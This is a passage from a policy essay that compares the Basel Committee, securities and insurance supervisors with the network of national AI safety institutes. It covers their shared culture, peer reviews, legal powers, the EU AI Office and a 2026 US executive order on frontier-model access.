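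In this case officials persuaded each other, then used the Committee's standing to persuade others. The first chairman, George Blunden, had encouraged this in 1975, when he said it was "perfectly legitimate" for members to cite the Committee's decisions in discussions with their own banks. Drach's account of the episode includes no threat to exclude foreign banks. Persuasion did not remove every obstacle. Swiss banks resisted because the method showed that several of them had too little capital, and German officials had to rely on a gentlemen's agreement with their banks until they had a legal basis.

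The Committee also spread its outlook beyond its members. From 1979 it held conferences roughly every two years for supervisors from about a hundred countries. Cooke wanted as many supervisors as possible to feel part of a larger "family", and a Dutch delegate hoped that the 1988 conference would win broad support for the new capital standard.

### Friction inside the club

About half of the Committee's members came from supervisory bodies or departments, and half from the foreign exchange departments of central banks. In Germany, Switzerland, Japan and the United States, some delegates worked for agencies outside the central bank, and Drach notes that rivalry between these agencies and the central banks could be serious. Around 1980, the Committee also had tense relations with another BIS expert group that studied international lending in terms of the whole economy.

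The members' common outlook helped them less when the subject was capital. In 1984 Paul Volcker, the head of the US Federal Reserve, obtained a new mandate for the Committee to work on bringing capital rules closer together. Japan, France and Germany opposed this work. New arrangements allowed Cooke to make recommendations without every member's support and gave the secretariat more experts in supervision.

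Several writers, including Goodhart, say the governors did not interfere much, partly because supervision was an esoteric subject. Drach agrees that the members had some independence but reports that the governors put considerable pressure on the capital negotiations. The supervisors' common outlook seems to have been enough to produce the Concordat and consolidated supervision, but the 1988 Accord also required pressure from the governors.

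The institutes' lack of a governors' circle therefore matters more than the lack of old friendships among their staff. Basel's supervisors developed their common outlook largely after 1975, but they reported to governors who already knew each other and usually kept their posts through elections. The institutes mostly answer to ministers. The nearest equivalent to the governors' meetings may be gatherings like the one Canada's AI minister held for like-minded ministers in September 2026, but ministers may leave office between meetings.

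### Who works at the institutes

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both companies. The institute is an unusual member of the Network. In October 2024 it had more than ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Basel's members also differed in size, but most sent people from large, established agencies.

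Staff also move from the institutes to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 after about a year and then joined Anthropic. American delegates to the Basel Committee averaged little more than a year in the job, but the Federal Reserve was already six decades old when it first sent someone to the Committee, and it had plenty of experienced people who could take over. An institute loses a larger share of its experience when a senior person leaves.

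Britain has coordinated the Network only since December 2025. The early Basel Committee also relied on one country for much of its organising, so this is not necessarily a weakness. Its first two chairmen and two of its secretaries came from the Bank of England. However, the Committee got a permanent home and some of its staff from the BIS, which earned its own income as a bank. The Network's coordinator depends on money from the British government.

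### A common tool

The institutes' staff probably have more technical training in common than Basel's first members did. Many evaluators know machine learning, read the same research and test the same models. They also share software. UK AISI developed the evaluation software Inspect and made it freely available, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, as do independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere.

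An evaluator builds a test in Inspect by supplying a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a method of scoring the results. The software runs the test and keeps a log, so another institute can repeat the test or check the log for mistakes. Basel's supervisors had no tool as convenient as this in 1975, when they were still explaining their national systems to each other.

But two institutes can use the same software and reach very different results. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will expect a 20% success rate. An institute that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will expect about 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Inspect can record which method an institute used, but officials still have to agree on which success rate matters.

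Basel's members had practice at that kind of judgement. They had authority over banks at home, and Drach finds that their expertise came mainly from professional experience. Most institute staff have never had to decide whether a company may release a model. They may agree on how to run a test but not know whether they would agree on how to act on the result.

### Whether officials or researchers form the community

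AI safety researchers arguably shared a culture before the institutes existed. *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) described overlapping groups that drew on the study of threats to human survival and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions held the community together, and its members worked in companies, universities and policy organisations.

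The study is good evidence that researchers formed a community in 2023, but it is weak evidence about the officials in the Network today, because it appeared as the first institutes were opening and did not survey their staff. Someone who joined the Japanese or Kenyan institute from the civil service may share few of these beliefs. Even researchers who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether to pause its development or build it carefully. Central bankers in the early 1980s similarly feared a banking collapse before they agreed on a remedy.

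A community that includes company employees can also divide officials' loyalties. A British evaluator may have more former colleagues at Google DeepMind than at the Korean institute, and may hope to return to the industry, which pays better. Bank supervisors also moved into banking, but most had legal authority over the banks while in office. An institute that annoys a developer can lose access to the developer's models, and its staff may lose the chance to work there later.

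None of this proves that evaluators go easy on the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and researchers often value their own reputation for finding faults. Former employees of the companies also know where to look for them. But while researchers can earn a reputation among their peers by testing well, a club of regulators also needs members who will back each other when a company or a government objects.

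Officials could form stronger ties by working in each other's offices. Britain and Canada are exploring staff exchanges under their October 2026 partnership. If these go ahead, they would resemble the French supervisors' postings to New York. A small group that works closely together can also help a larger one, as the Groupe de Contact did when Coljé's paper went to Basel.

However, the partnership may build ties among a different group from the Network. The UK government says the two countries plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Six of the Network's ten members are outside the alliance: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. If the closest working relationships develop among security officials in the other four, the Network could end up with an inner club that excludes these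 six from its most important discussions.

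## Which financial networks produced standards that countries followed

Officials who agree on a standard still have to get it into their own countries' rules. Researchers have compared many countries to see which followed common rules for banks and stock markets, and the Basel Committee has graded its own members since 2012. Securities regulators also tried to write capital standards but failed in 1992, and insurance supervisors took about a decade to write theirs, although both groups met several of the five conditions.

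### Countries that adopted the 1988 Accord

*Compliance with International Soft Law* (Ho 2002) examined 107 countries to see which economic and political traits were associated with implementing the 1988 Accord. (Lawyers use "soft law" to mean written commitments that are not legally binding.) This kind of study compares countries that differ in one trait, such as democracy, while allowing for their other differences.

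Democracies were more likely to implement the Accord, which was one of Ho's most robust results. Market forces explained part of the pattern, which is consistent with Simmons's theory. The evidence that corruption and divided government held countries back was weaker. Countries that had suffered a banking crisis were less likely to implement the Accord, so lessons from their own failures do not seem to have led governments to adopt it.

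Cost may explain the result for crises. Suppose a country's banks have $1,000 million of risk-weighted assets and $40 million of capital after a crisis. To reach the Accord's 8% minimum, they must raise another $40 million or halve their risk-weighted assets. If a neighboring country's banks have the same assets but already hold $80 million of capital, their government can adopt the Accord at no cost. Countries may therefore have been most likely to adopt the Accord when it required the least change. If so, a count of adopting countries exaggerates its effect.

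Quillin (2004), in *The effects of international soft law on state behaviour*, compared how closely 18 developed states followed the Basel Accord between 1988 and 2000. The degree of compliance matters because adoption alone was so common. Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had implemented the Accord by the late 1990s, without any systematic political effort to spread it.

*Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?* (Chey, 2007) challenged the market explanation with the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, neither of which had helped to write the Accord. Two cases can reveal causes that a large dataset misses, although they cannot overturn a pattern across 107 countries. For example, if a foreign supervisor refuses a Korean bank a branch until Korea adopts the Accord, a statistical study may record only that a country with international banks adopted it.

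None of this work tests the five conditions directly. Only a dozen countries sat on the Committee in 1988, so a study of 107 countries mostly shows how a finished standard spread and provides little evidence of how the negotiators agreed on it.

### Cooperation and insider-trading law

Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, came closer to testing whether a regulatory network changes national law. They studied insider trading, which is trading shares using information the public does not have, in 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. During that period, securities regulators built a network through the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) and agreements between pairs of countries. They found that cooperation among regulators was related to countries' rules becoming more alike.

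Scholars disagree about why countries followed these standards. Regulators may have persuaded each other, as Slaughter would expect, or weaker countries may have followed powerful ones. Later researchers have cited Bach and Newman's study to support the second view.

Selection is also a problem, because regulators choose whether to join. Suppose that 40 of 50 countries in a network ban insider trading, while only 20 of 50 outside it do. If governments that already planned a ban were keener to join, some or all of the difference between 80% and 40% would have existed without the network. Researchers can use thirty years of data to check whether a law came before or after cooperation began, but a government may have decided on both at once. Bach and Newman (2014), in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, later studied what leads countries to join.

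The same difficulty arises with the AI institutes. If members of the Network pass stricter AI laws than other countries, this may be because governments worried about AI were the ones that founded institutes.

### The Committee's grades for its members

The Committee calls its peer reviews the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. A team of officials from other members compares a country's rules with the text of Basel III, the standards the Committee wrote after the 2008 financial crisis. The team grades each part and then the whole as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The grade depends on how much a gap could affect financial stability or fair competition between banks, so a country can depart from the text on small points and still receive the top grade.

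By the end of 2016 the Basel Committee had graded the main capital rules of all its members, counting the European Union and its member states as one. It graded 15 of the 19 sets of rules compliant, those of the United States, South Korea and Indonesia largely compliant, and the EU's materially non-compliant.

Of the twelve countries that had sat on the Committee since the 1970s, only Canada, Japan and Switzerland received the top grade, as did newer members such as China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. The other nine founders, which fell short, were the United States and eight countries then in the EU. This is some evidence against the idea that a long-shared professional culture makes countries comply. The EU received a single grade, so these nine countries count as only two cases, but those two large markets also had the least to fear from their peers.

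The EU's lowest grade from the Basel Committee was for a rule on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the risk that the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy. European law exempted many contracts with ordinary companies to keep those contracts cheap. The Committee published its criticism in 2014, but European legislators kept the exemption when they revised the law ten years later, and the EU faced no penalty.

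The assessments still had some effect. Many countries amended their rules during the reviews, so their final grades don't reflect gaps that existed when the review began. An official who wants to close a gap can also tell a finance ministry that foreign colleagues are about to publish a report on it. The Network could use reviews in the same way without new legal powers, but its members would first need a text specific enough to grade against. They could try this with the Network's guidance on testing by having one institute check how another ran and reported an evaluation.

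### Compliance on paper

Grades of this kind measure what a country's rules require, but supervisors can apply good rules leniently. Scholars call this cosmetic compliance, in which authorities help banks meet the letter of a standard while letting them defeat its purpose.

Japan in the late 1990s is the usual example of weak enforcement of the Basel capital rules. Its banks had lent heavily against land and shares, whose prices then collapsed. Strict enforcement would have forced many banks to close or to cut lending during a recession. The government instead let them value their shares at the purchase price when that was higher than the market price, and count as capital part of the increase in the value of land they had bought decades earlier. Supervisors also tolerated low estimates of bad loans.

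Tax credits also helped banks report more capital. A bank can often deduct past losses from future profits and so pay less tax later. It can record the expected saving as an asset, which raises its capital. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $1,000 million and reports capital of $80 million, of which $30 million is expected tax savings. Its official capital ratio is 8%. If the bank never makes enough profit to use the credits, its real capital is $50 million, or 5%. The credits therefore lose value when the bank is in trouble, which is when it most needs capital.

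The Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan reported a capital ratio of about 10% in March 1998, but the government nationalised it as insolvent that October. In 2003 the auditors of another large bank, Resona, refused to count as many years of tax savings as its managers wanted. Resona's ratio fell to about 2%, and the government had to rescue it.

Japan had helped to write the standard, its officials had legal powers over the banks, and the capital ratio gave everyone a clear metric. Its peers could also see the problem, since foreign banks charged Japanese banks extra interest from 1995 onwards. But supervisors lacked a reason to use their powers against banks whose failure would have hurt the whole economy. Verdier's account, in which national regulators answer to people at home, fits the Japanese case better than the idea that one of these conditions was missing.

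Outside reviewers may also have reasons to withhold criticism. Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, studied financial standards in East Asia after the 1997 crisis and doubted that international institutions had a strong interest in exposing poor compliance. Publishing a harsh verdict can frighten investors and bring on the crisis an institution is trying to prevent. The institution may also lose the cooperation of the government it has criticised.

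An AI standard would be open to similar manoeuvres. If it required developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, a lenient authority could accept a short test with weak prompts. The developer would formally comply, and foreign officials who saw only the result would have trouble telling whether the model passed because it was safe or because the test was poor.

### Securities regulators in 1992

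Securities firms trade shares and bonds for customers and for themselves. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, IOSCO and the Basel Committee tried to agree on how much capital these firms, and banks in the same business, should hold against a fall in prices. A common rule appealed especially to European governments because German banks, which could both lend and trade shares, were about to compete across the EEC with British trading firms, many of which were separate companies.

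The regulators could not agree on how to treat a firm whose bets partly offset each other. Suppose a firm owns $100 million of shares and has also sold $100 million of borrowed shares in other companies. If the whole market falls, it loses on the first position and gains on the second. Most European regulators favoured a capital charge equal to one percentage of all positions added together plus another percentage of the difference between the two sides. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave less credit for offsetting positions, because shares in different companies do not always move together.

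In a simplified version, the charge is 4% of the total plus 8% of the difference under the European approach, and 15% of the larger side under a stricter rule.

| Firm's positions | European approach | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owns $100 million of shares, no borrowed shares sold | $4 million + $8 million = $12 million | $15 million |
| Owns $100 million, has sold $100 million of borrowed shares | $8 million + $0 = $8 million | $15 million |

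The two rules differ by $3 million for the firm with shares on one side only, and negotiators might have agreed on a figure in between. When a firm has offsetting positions, the stricter rule requires almost twice as much as the other, and raising the percentages cannot settle the disagreement about how much the second position protects the firm.

At IOSCO's annual conference in London in October 1992, the SEC's chairman, Richard Breeden, rejected the proposed minimum capital requirement for securities firms because he thought it dangerously low, and the talks collapsed. The EEC adopted its own directive in 1993, and in 1996 the Basel Committee issued a capital rule for banks' trading that did not cover independent securities firms.

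The securities regulators had legal powers in the largest markets, and the SEC was more independent of the government of the day than many central banks were. They also had agreements to share confidential information about suspected fraud. They lacked an agreed metric, but bank supervisors had also lacked one at the start of the 1980s and later created one. David Singer, whose theory of banking regulation also covers securities, points to the lack of pressure on the SEC. American securities firms were competitive and Congress was not demanding tougher capital rules for them, so the SEC had little to gain from a compromise.

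The SEC had even less need to compromise because of how foreign firms entered the American market. A foreign bank could do business in New York through a branch that relied on its parent's capital, so American bank supervisors cared what the parent's home authority required. A foreign securities firm usually had to set up an American subsidiary that met the SEC's own capital rule. The SEC could therefore protect American customers without an international agreement more easily than bank supervisors could.

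AI models resemble bank branches in that the host country depends on what was done in the home country. A British hospital using a model that runs in an American data centre depends on what the developer did in the United States. Britain cannot require a separate British version with safer training, at least not at a reasonable price. Host countries therefore have a strong reason to want a common standard, while the American authorities have less need of one because they are the home authority for most frontier developers.

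IOSCO did better at tasks other than setting capital standards. Kempthorne's *Governing International Securities Markets* traces how it created and strengthened four standards between 1991 and 2010, on cross-border financial crime, the principles of securities regulation, credit rating agencies and hedge funds. Kempthorne attributes them to the varying influence of the network of regulators, national legislatures and states. Much the same regulators thus agreed on fighting fraud but not on capital. Verdier's distinction can explain this difference, because the regulators wanted the same thing on fraud while their interests conflicted on capital. Their culture and legal powers cannot explain it, because both were present each time.

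### Two ways to value an insurer

On 5 December 2024 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors adopted the Insurance Capital Standard, which it announced as the first comprehensive global capital standard for insurance supervision (IAIS 2024). Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2025) explains that under the standard, supervisors should intervene in an insurer whose capital falls below a set level. The standard applies to internationally active groups, which must sell insurance in at least three jurisdictions and meet a size threshold, given in Kramer Levin's *IAIS Adopts Group Capital Standard* as $50 billion of assets or $10 billion of premiums.

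Skadden describes the adoption as the end of a decade of development. Insurance supervisors had the legal power to license and intervene in insurers, as bank supervisors had with banks, but they had much more trouble agreeing on a metric.

An insurer's capital is the value of its assets minus the value of what it owes policyholders, and a life insurer may owe money that is not due for decades. Suppose it must pay $100 million in 30 years. At an interest rate of 4%, it needs $30.8 million today, because 100 ÷ 1.04³⁰ = 30.8. At 3%, it needs $41.2 million. An insurer with $36 million of assets therefore has $5.2 million of capital at 4% but is $5.2 million short at 3%.

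The global insurance capital standard uses current market conditions to value both an insurer's assets and its promises to policyholders. If interest rates fall, the reported cost of those promises rises immediately, although the insurer's bonds usually gain value too and offset part of the increase. American rules for life insurance have traditionally fixed the interest rate when the insurer sells the policy, so the reported cost moves much less. Supporters of market valuation say it reveals trouble early. American regulators argued that the global standard would hurt American life and annuity insurers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Makes Peace With International Insurance Capital Standards Group* (2024). (An annuity pays its owner a regular income, often for life.) An insurer that expects large swings in its reported capital may stop selling long-term guarantees or charge more for them.

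The United States developed a different method, the Aggregation Method, which adds up the capital and the capital requirements that each company in a group reports under local rules. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) did not require either side to give up its method. In November 2024 its executive committee found that an American version of the Aggregation Method "provides a basis" for producing comparable outcomes, but it also listed areas where the United States still had work to do (IAIS 2024).

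This compromise got the standard adopted, but it weakened the metric. If two methods produce different ratios for the same insurer, an investor cannot directly compare an American group with a European one. Methods that agree when interest rates are steady may also disagree when rates fall sharply, so comparability has to be rechecked whenever markets change.

Accepting different methods may still be more realistic for the institutes than waiting for a single one. Britain and the United States could each keep their own tests for dangerous abilities and run both on the same set of models. If the tests flagged the same models, each country could accept the other's results. But the countries would have to agree in advance on how much the results could differ. Suppose each test flags 8 of 100 models, but only 4 models appear on both lists. The tests would look equally strict even though their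 results differed for 8 of the 12 models flagged by at least one.

### What three networks can establish

The three attempts at a capital standard compare as follows. The judgements are necessarily rough, because conditions varied from country to country.

| | Bank supervisors, 1988 | Securities regulators, 1992 | Insurance supervisors, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers over firms | Yes, in most members | Yes, in the largest markets | Yes |
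| Independence from government | Mixed | Mixed, strong in the United States | Mixed |
| Shared professional culture | Yes, on supervision | Partial | Partial |
| Ways to share confidential information | Yes, largely informal | Yes, mainly for fraud cases | Yes |
| Clear metric | Agreed during the talks | No | Two methods, accepted as comparable |
| Largest market wanted a common rule | Yes | No | Only if it could keep its method |
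| Result | Standard | No standard | Standard after a decade |

In the table, both the metric and the attitude of the United States vary with the result. Either could be the cause, or American interest could have produced a metric. A country has a reason to compromise on measurement if it wants an agreement, and can always find fault with the formula if it doesn't.

More statistical analysis will not settle which conditions led countries to adopt a network's standard. Five conditions, each present or absent, can occur in 32 combinations, or 64 if American support is added as a sixth. Three networks can cover at most three of these. Data on 107 or 116 countries do not help much, because conditions that belong to a network, such as an agreed metric, are the same for every country deciding whether to adopt its standard.

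The records are also biased towards success. A committee that produces a famous standard keeps archives and attracts historians, while one that stops meeting after a few years may leave only some letters. Imagine that 20 groups of officials had a strong shared culture and 4 of them produced a standard. If historians know about those 4 and only one of the failures, a shared culture will seem to lead to a standard in 80% of cases, although the true figure is 20%. The 1992 failure is useful evidence partly because it was public enough to leave a record.

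In 1992, the securities regulators had legal powers and ways to share information but did not produce a capital standard, so those two conditions were not sufficient. A single metric was not strictly necessary for such a standard in 2024. The evidence does not show whether the AI institutes would succeed if they met one more condition.

### The United States and the last part of Basel III

The Basel Committee has trouble getting its most powerful member, the United States, to adopt its standards on time. The committee agreed on the last part of Basel III in December 2017, largely to limit how far big banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models. The deadline was January 2023, after a delay for the pandemic, but the United States had not proposed its rules by then.

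In July 2023, American regulators proposed raising capital requirements sharply. The proposal differed significantly from the Basel text, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), and failed because Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors opposed it. Critics said it would make lending more expensive and weaken American banks against foreign rivals, another instance of the regulator's dilemma. In March 2026, under a new administration, the agencies proposed a package that would lower requirements overall.

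| Plan | Projected change in required capital | Banks in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal | +16% | Affected bank holding companies |
| 2024 revision | +9% | The largest, globally important banks |
| 2026 package | −4.8% | The biggest banks |

The first two figures come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) and the third from Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026). All three refer to common equity, the highest-quality capital, which is mainly shareholders' money. The groups of banks differ slightly, but the plans clearly shifted from raising the requirement to lowering it. A bank that had to hold $100 billion would have needed about $116 billion under the first plan and would need about $95 billion under the third.

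The package would lower total capital requirements without rejecting Basel III. It includes the missing Basel rules, which regulators expected would by themselves raise requirements slightly for the largest banks, Bloomberg Government reported. The reduction comes from other changes, including a smaller extra capital requirement for the most important banks. Officials said this would bring that requirement closer to international standards. Since Basel sets minimums, a country may cut requirements that were above them and still comply. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) states that capital would remain substantially higher than before the 2008 crisis.

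Foreign assessors may still object to some details. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would exempt "client-facing" derivatives from the capital requirement for changes in creditworthiness. The EU received its worst mark over the same requirement. Michael Barr, the governor who had led the 2023 effort, voted against the package and called significant reductions in capital requirements "unnecessary and unwise".

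The proposal also gave banks no compliance date, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in May in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. On 1 December the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected to finish the rules shortly. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Board has scheduled a vote for 10 December 2026. If the Board approves the rules, the United States will have adopted the last part of Basel III almost four years after the deadline.

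No other member has shut out American banks because of the delay, but some have slowed down themselves. The EU twice postponed its new rules for banks' trading, citing the need for fair competition with American banks, and the American proposal of March 2026 prompted new demands in Europe for similar treatment. In the 1980s the United States and Britain could press others to adopt a stricter rule because they were ready to adopt it themselves. When the country with the largest market delays, the same fear of losing business gives the others a reason to wait. The AI institutes would face this problem sooner than the Basel Committee did, because the country with most frontier developers has not yet adopted a standard for the others to match.

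## What the law lets bank supervisors and AI institutes demand

An international standard changes what a company does only if a national authority can enforce it. American agencies wrote the 1988 Accord's minimum capital requirement into their own rules within about six months, and could then order a bank below the minimum to raise more capital. Most of the AI institutes have no power to order AI companies to meet a standard.

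### What a bank supervisor can do

American law gives bank supervisors broad powers. Nobody may open a bank without a federal or state charter. Banks must file detailed accounts every quarter, and examiners inspect each bank on site at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and sound. If they find an "unsafe or unsound" practice, their agency can hold a hearing and order the bank to stop. In an emergency, it can issue an immediate temporary order. It can also remove directors, impose fines of more than $2 million a day for the worst violations, and take away the bank's deposit insurance, without which few banks could survive. The bank can challenge these decisions in court.

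In 1966 Congress let bank supervisors order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it gave them a general power to fine. Their authority over capital was still uncertain in 1983, when a federal appeals court decided *First National Bank of Bellaire v. Comptroller of the Currency*. The Comptroller, who supervises national banks, had ordered a small Texas bank to hold capital equal to 7% of its assets. The court set that part of the order aside because the Comptroller had not produced enough evidence for it.

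Later that year Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act, which let the agencies set minimum capital levels and treat a shortfall as an unsafe practice in itself. It also told the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital. Without this law, an American bank that disliked the 1988 Accord might have sued with some hope of winning. The United States got the power it most needed for the Accord nine years after the Committee was founded, when the Committee was already discussing capital.

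Most of the other founding members also had banking laws by 1974. Switzerland's dated from 1934, Belgium's from 1935 and West Germany's from 1961. These laws differed a good deal, and none guaranteed strict supervision, which has to be judged from an authority's record. Japan's authorities, for example, had ample powers in the late 1990s and still let weak banks report healthy capital.

### Supervision by custom in London

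Britain had no general banking statute until the Banking Act 1979, five years after the Committee's founding. Before then, the Bank of England supervised banks by meeting bankers, asking about their business and telling them when it disapproved of something.

Bankers listened to the Bank of England because they needed it. The Bank decided whose bills of exchange (tradable short-term IOUs) it would buy, which affected how cheaply a merchant bank could borrow, and it was the lender they would turn to in a panic. Until 1979 a bank also needed official permission to deal in foreign currency. The Bank of England Act 1946 allowed the Bank to request information from bankers, make recommendations to them and, if the Treasury agreed, issue binding directions, though it never issued one.

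This system gave the Bank of England little hold over a group of smaller lenders, known as secondary or fringe banks. By the early 1970s they had borrowed short-term money and lent much of it against property. Some had only a certificate from the trade department exempting them from the moneylending laws. When one of them, London and County Securities, failed in late 1973, depositors began withdrawing money from similar firms. The Bank organised a rescue with the large clearing banks, which joined because it asked them to, and the loans eventually exceeded £1 billion.

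The crisis, together with a 1977 European directive that required member states to authorise their banks, led to the 1979 Act. Parliament still kept some of the old approach by separating "recognised banks" from "licensed" deposit-takers and giving the Bank a routine power to demand information only from the licensed ones. In 1984 Johnson Matthey Bankers, a recognised bank, got into trouble over a few very large loans, and the Bank had to rescue it. The Banking Act 1987 put all banks under one regime.

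Britain therefore had fewer formal powers than most other members when it supplied the Committee's chairman and helped write the Concordat. Statutory power cannot have been strictly necessary to join the Committee or to be useful in it. Custom worked as a substitute when a firm depended on the Bank of England for something it could not get elsewhere, but worked badly otherwise.

### Institutes that have to ask

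UK AISI has no legal power to see a model, so it would have to rely on developers depending on it, as British merchant banks depended on the Bank of England in 1974. It can offer developers skilled testers and a government's knowledge of how terrorists or hostile states might misuse their products. A company that refuses loses this help and some of the British government's goodwill. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and from American nonprofits. A developer that falls out with UK AISI can have its models tested by somebody else, whereas a merchant bank in 1974 had no alternative to the Bank of England.

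CAISI also works by agreement. Its parent agency, NIST, arranged with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their public release. These agreements bind a developer only for as long as it wants to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not cover every frontier company and did not provide for informing the public about the tests.

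Japan's 2025 AI promotion law allows the government to investigate misuse and give companies guidance. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the law contains no fines, so the Japanese institute cannot threaten a developer with penalties.

South Korea has gone further. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's institute a legal basis and places safety duties on the developers of very large models. But the powers belong to the science ministry, which can demand documents, investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year for fines. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but an order to stop would matter more if the company wanted to keep its Korean customers.

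Germany, which is outside the Network, has chosen an institute without powers. Its National Security Council took the decision on 8 June 2026, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The institute has begun as a "virtual" body that draws on capacity at the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency. Both are regulators, but the institute's mandate is non-regulatory. Its permanent legal form and scope have not yet been decided.

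Interest groups had urged Germany to separate the institute clearly from the regulators so that developers would trust it. The argument has merit, because an engineer may be franker about a model's faults with a scientist than with an official who can fine the company. Yet a body without powers finds out only what developers choose to tell it, and they have most reason to hold back when a fault is serious. Bank examiners also depend on frank conversations, but they can inspect a bank's records if they suspect someone is hiding a problem. Germany may not need a more powerful institute because a European regulator already has some of the stronger powers.

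### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office regulates general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) under the AI Act of 2024. Their developers must keep technical documentation and give some of it to the authorities on request. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

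Article 91 allows the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to demand documents and information. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can evaluate a model when documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Article 93 allows it to ask a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

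Although the Act uses the word "request", Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one or refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million.

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models.

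The EU AI Office still lacks a bank supervisor's power to refuse permission in advance. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, but needs no licence to release the model. Models that developers use only internally can also fall outside the Act. The Commission's powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge whether it would use the strongest of them against an American company.

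| Power | American bank supervisors | EU AI Office | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| License a firm or product in advance | Yes | No | No |
| Demand information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspect or test | Yes, routinely and on site | Yes, under certain conditions | Only if the developer agrees |
| Order changes | Yes | Yes, backed by fines | No |
| Fine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Close a firm or withdraw a product | Yes | Yes, withdraw a model from the EU | No |

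The AI Office could carry out at least part of an international agreement in the EU, but it could not do so for the Network's other members. Most of the developers it would deal with also answer to a home government outside the EU.

### American power outside CAISI

The US government took much more control over frontier models during 2026 but gave little of that control to CAISI. The main text is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. He had dropped an earlier draft on 21 May. According to The Next Web, that draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models.

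The signed order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much weaker. It gives several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". News reports often shortened this to 30 days before release, but a company may let selected partners use a model well before the public can buy it, so the government's access may come earlier than those reports suggest.

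The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic intelligence, decides which models the order covers, based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground alone. The order never mentions CAISI. The departments consult NIST's director about the framework, but NIST is not among the bodies the NSA director must consult before designating a model. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes putting an intelligence agency in the lead on evaluating commercial AI as a significant choice.

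Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part without breaking the order. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Even if each of six developers had a 90% chance of submitting its next model, and they decided independently, the chance that all six would submit would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

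In practice, the companies seem less free to decide. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report from July that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had previously chosen their own early-access partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

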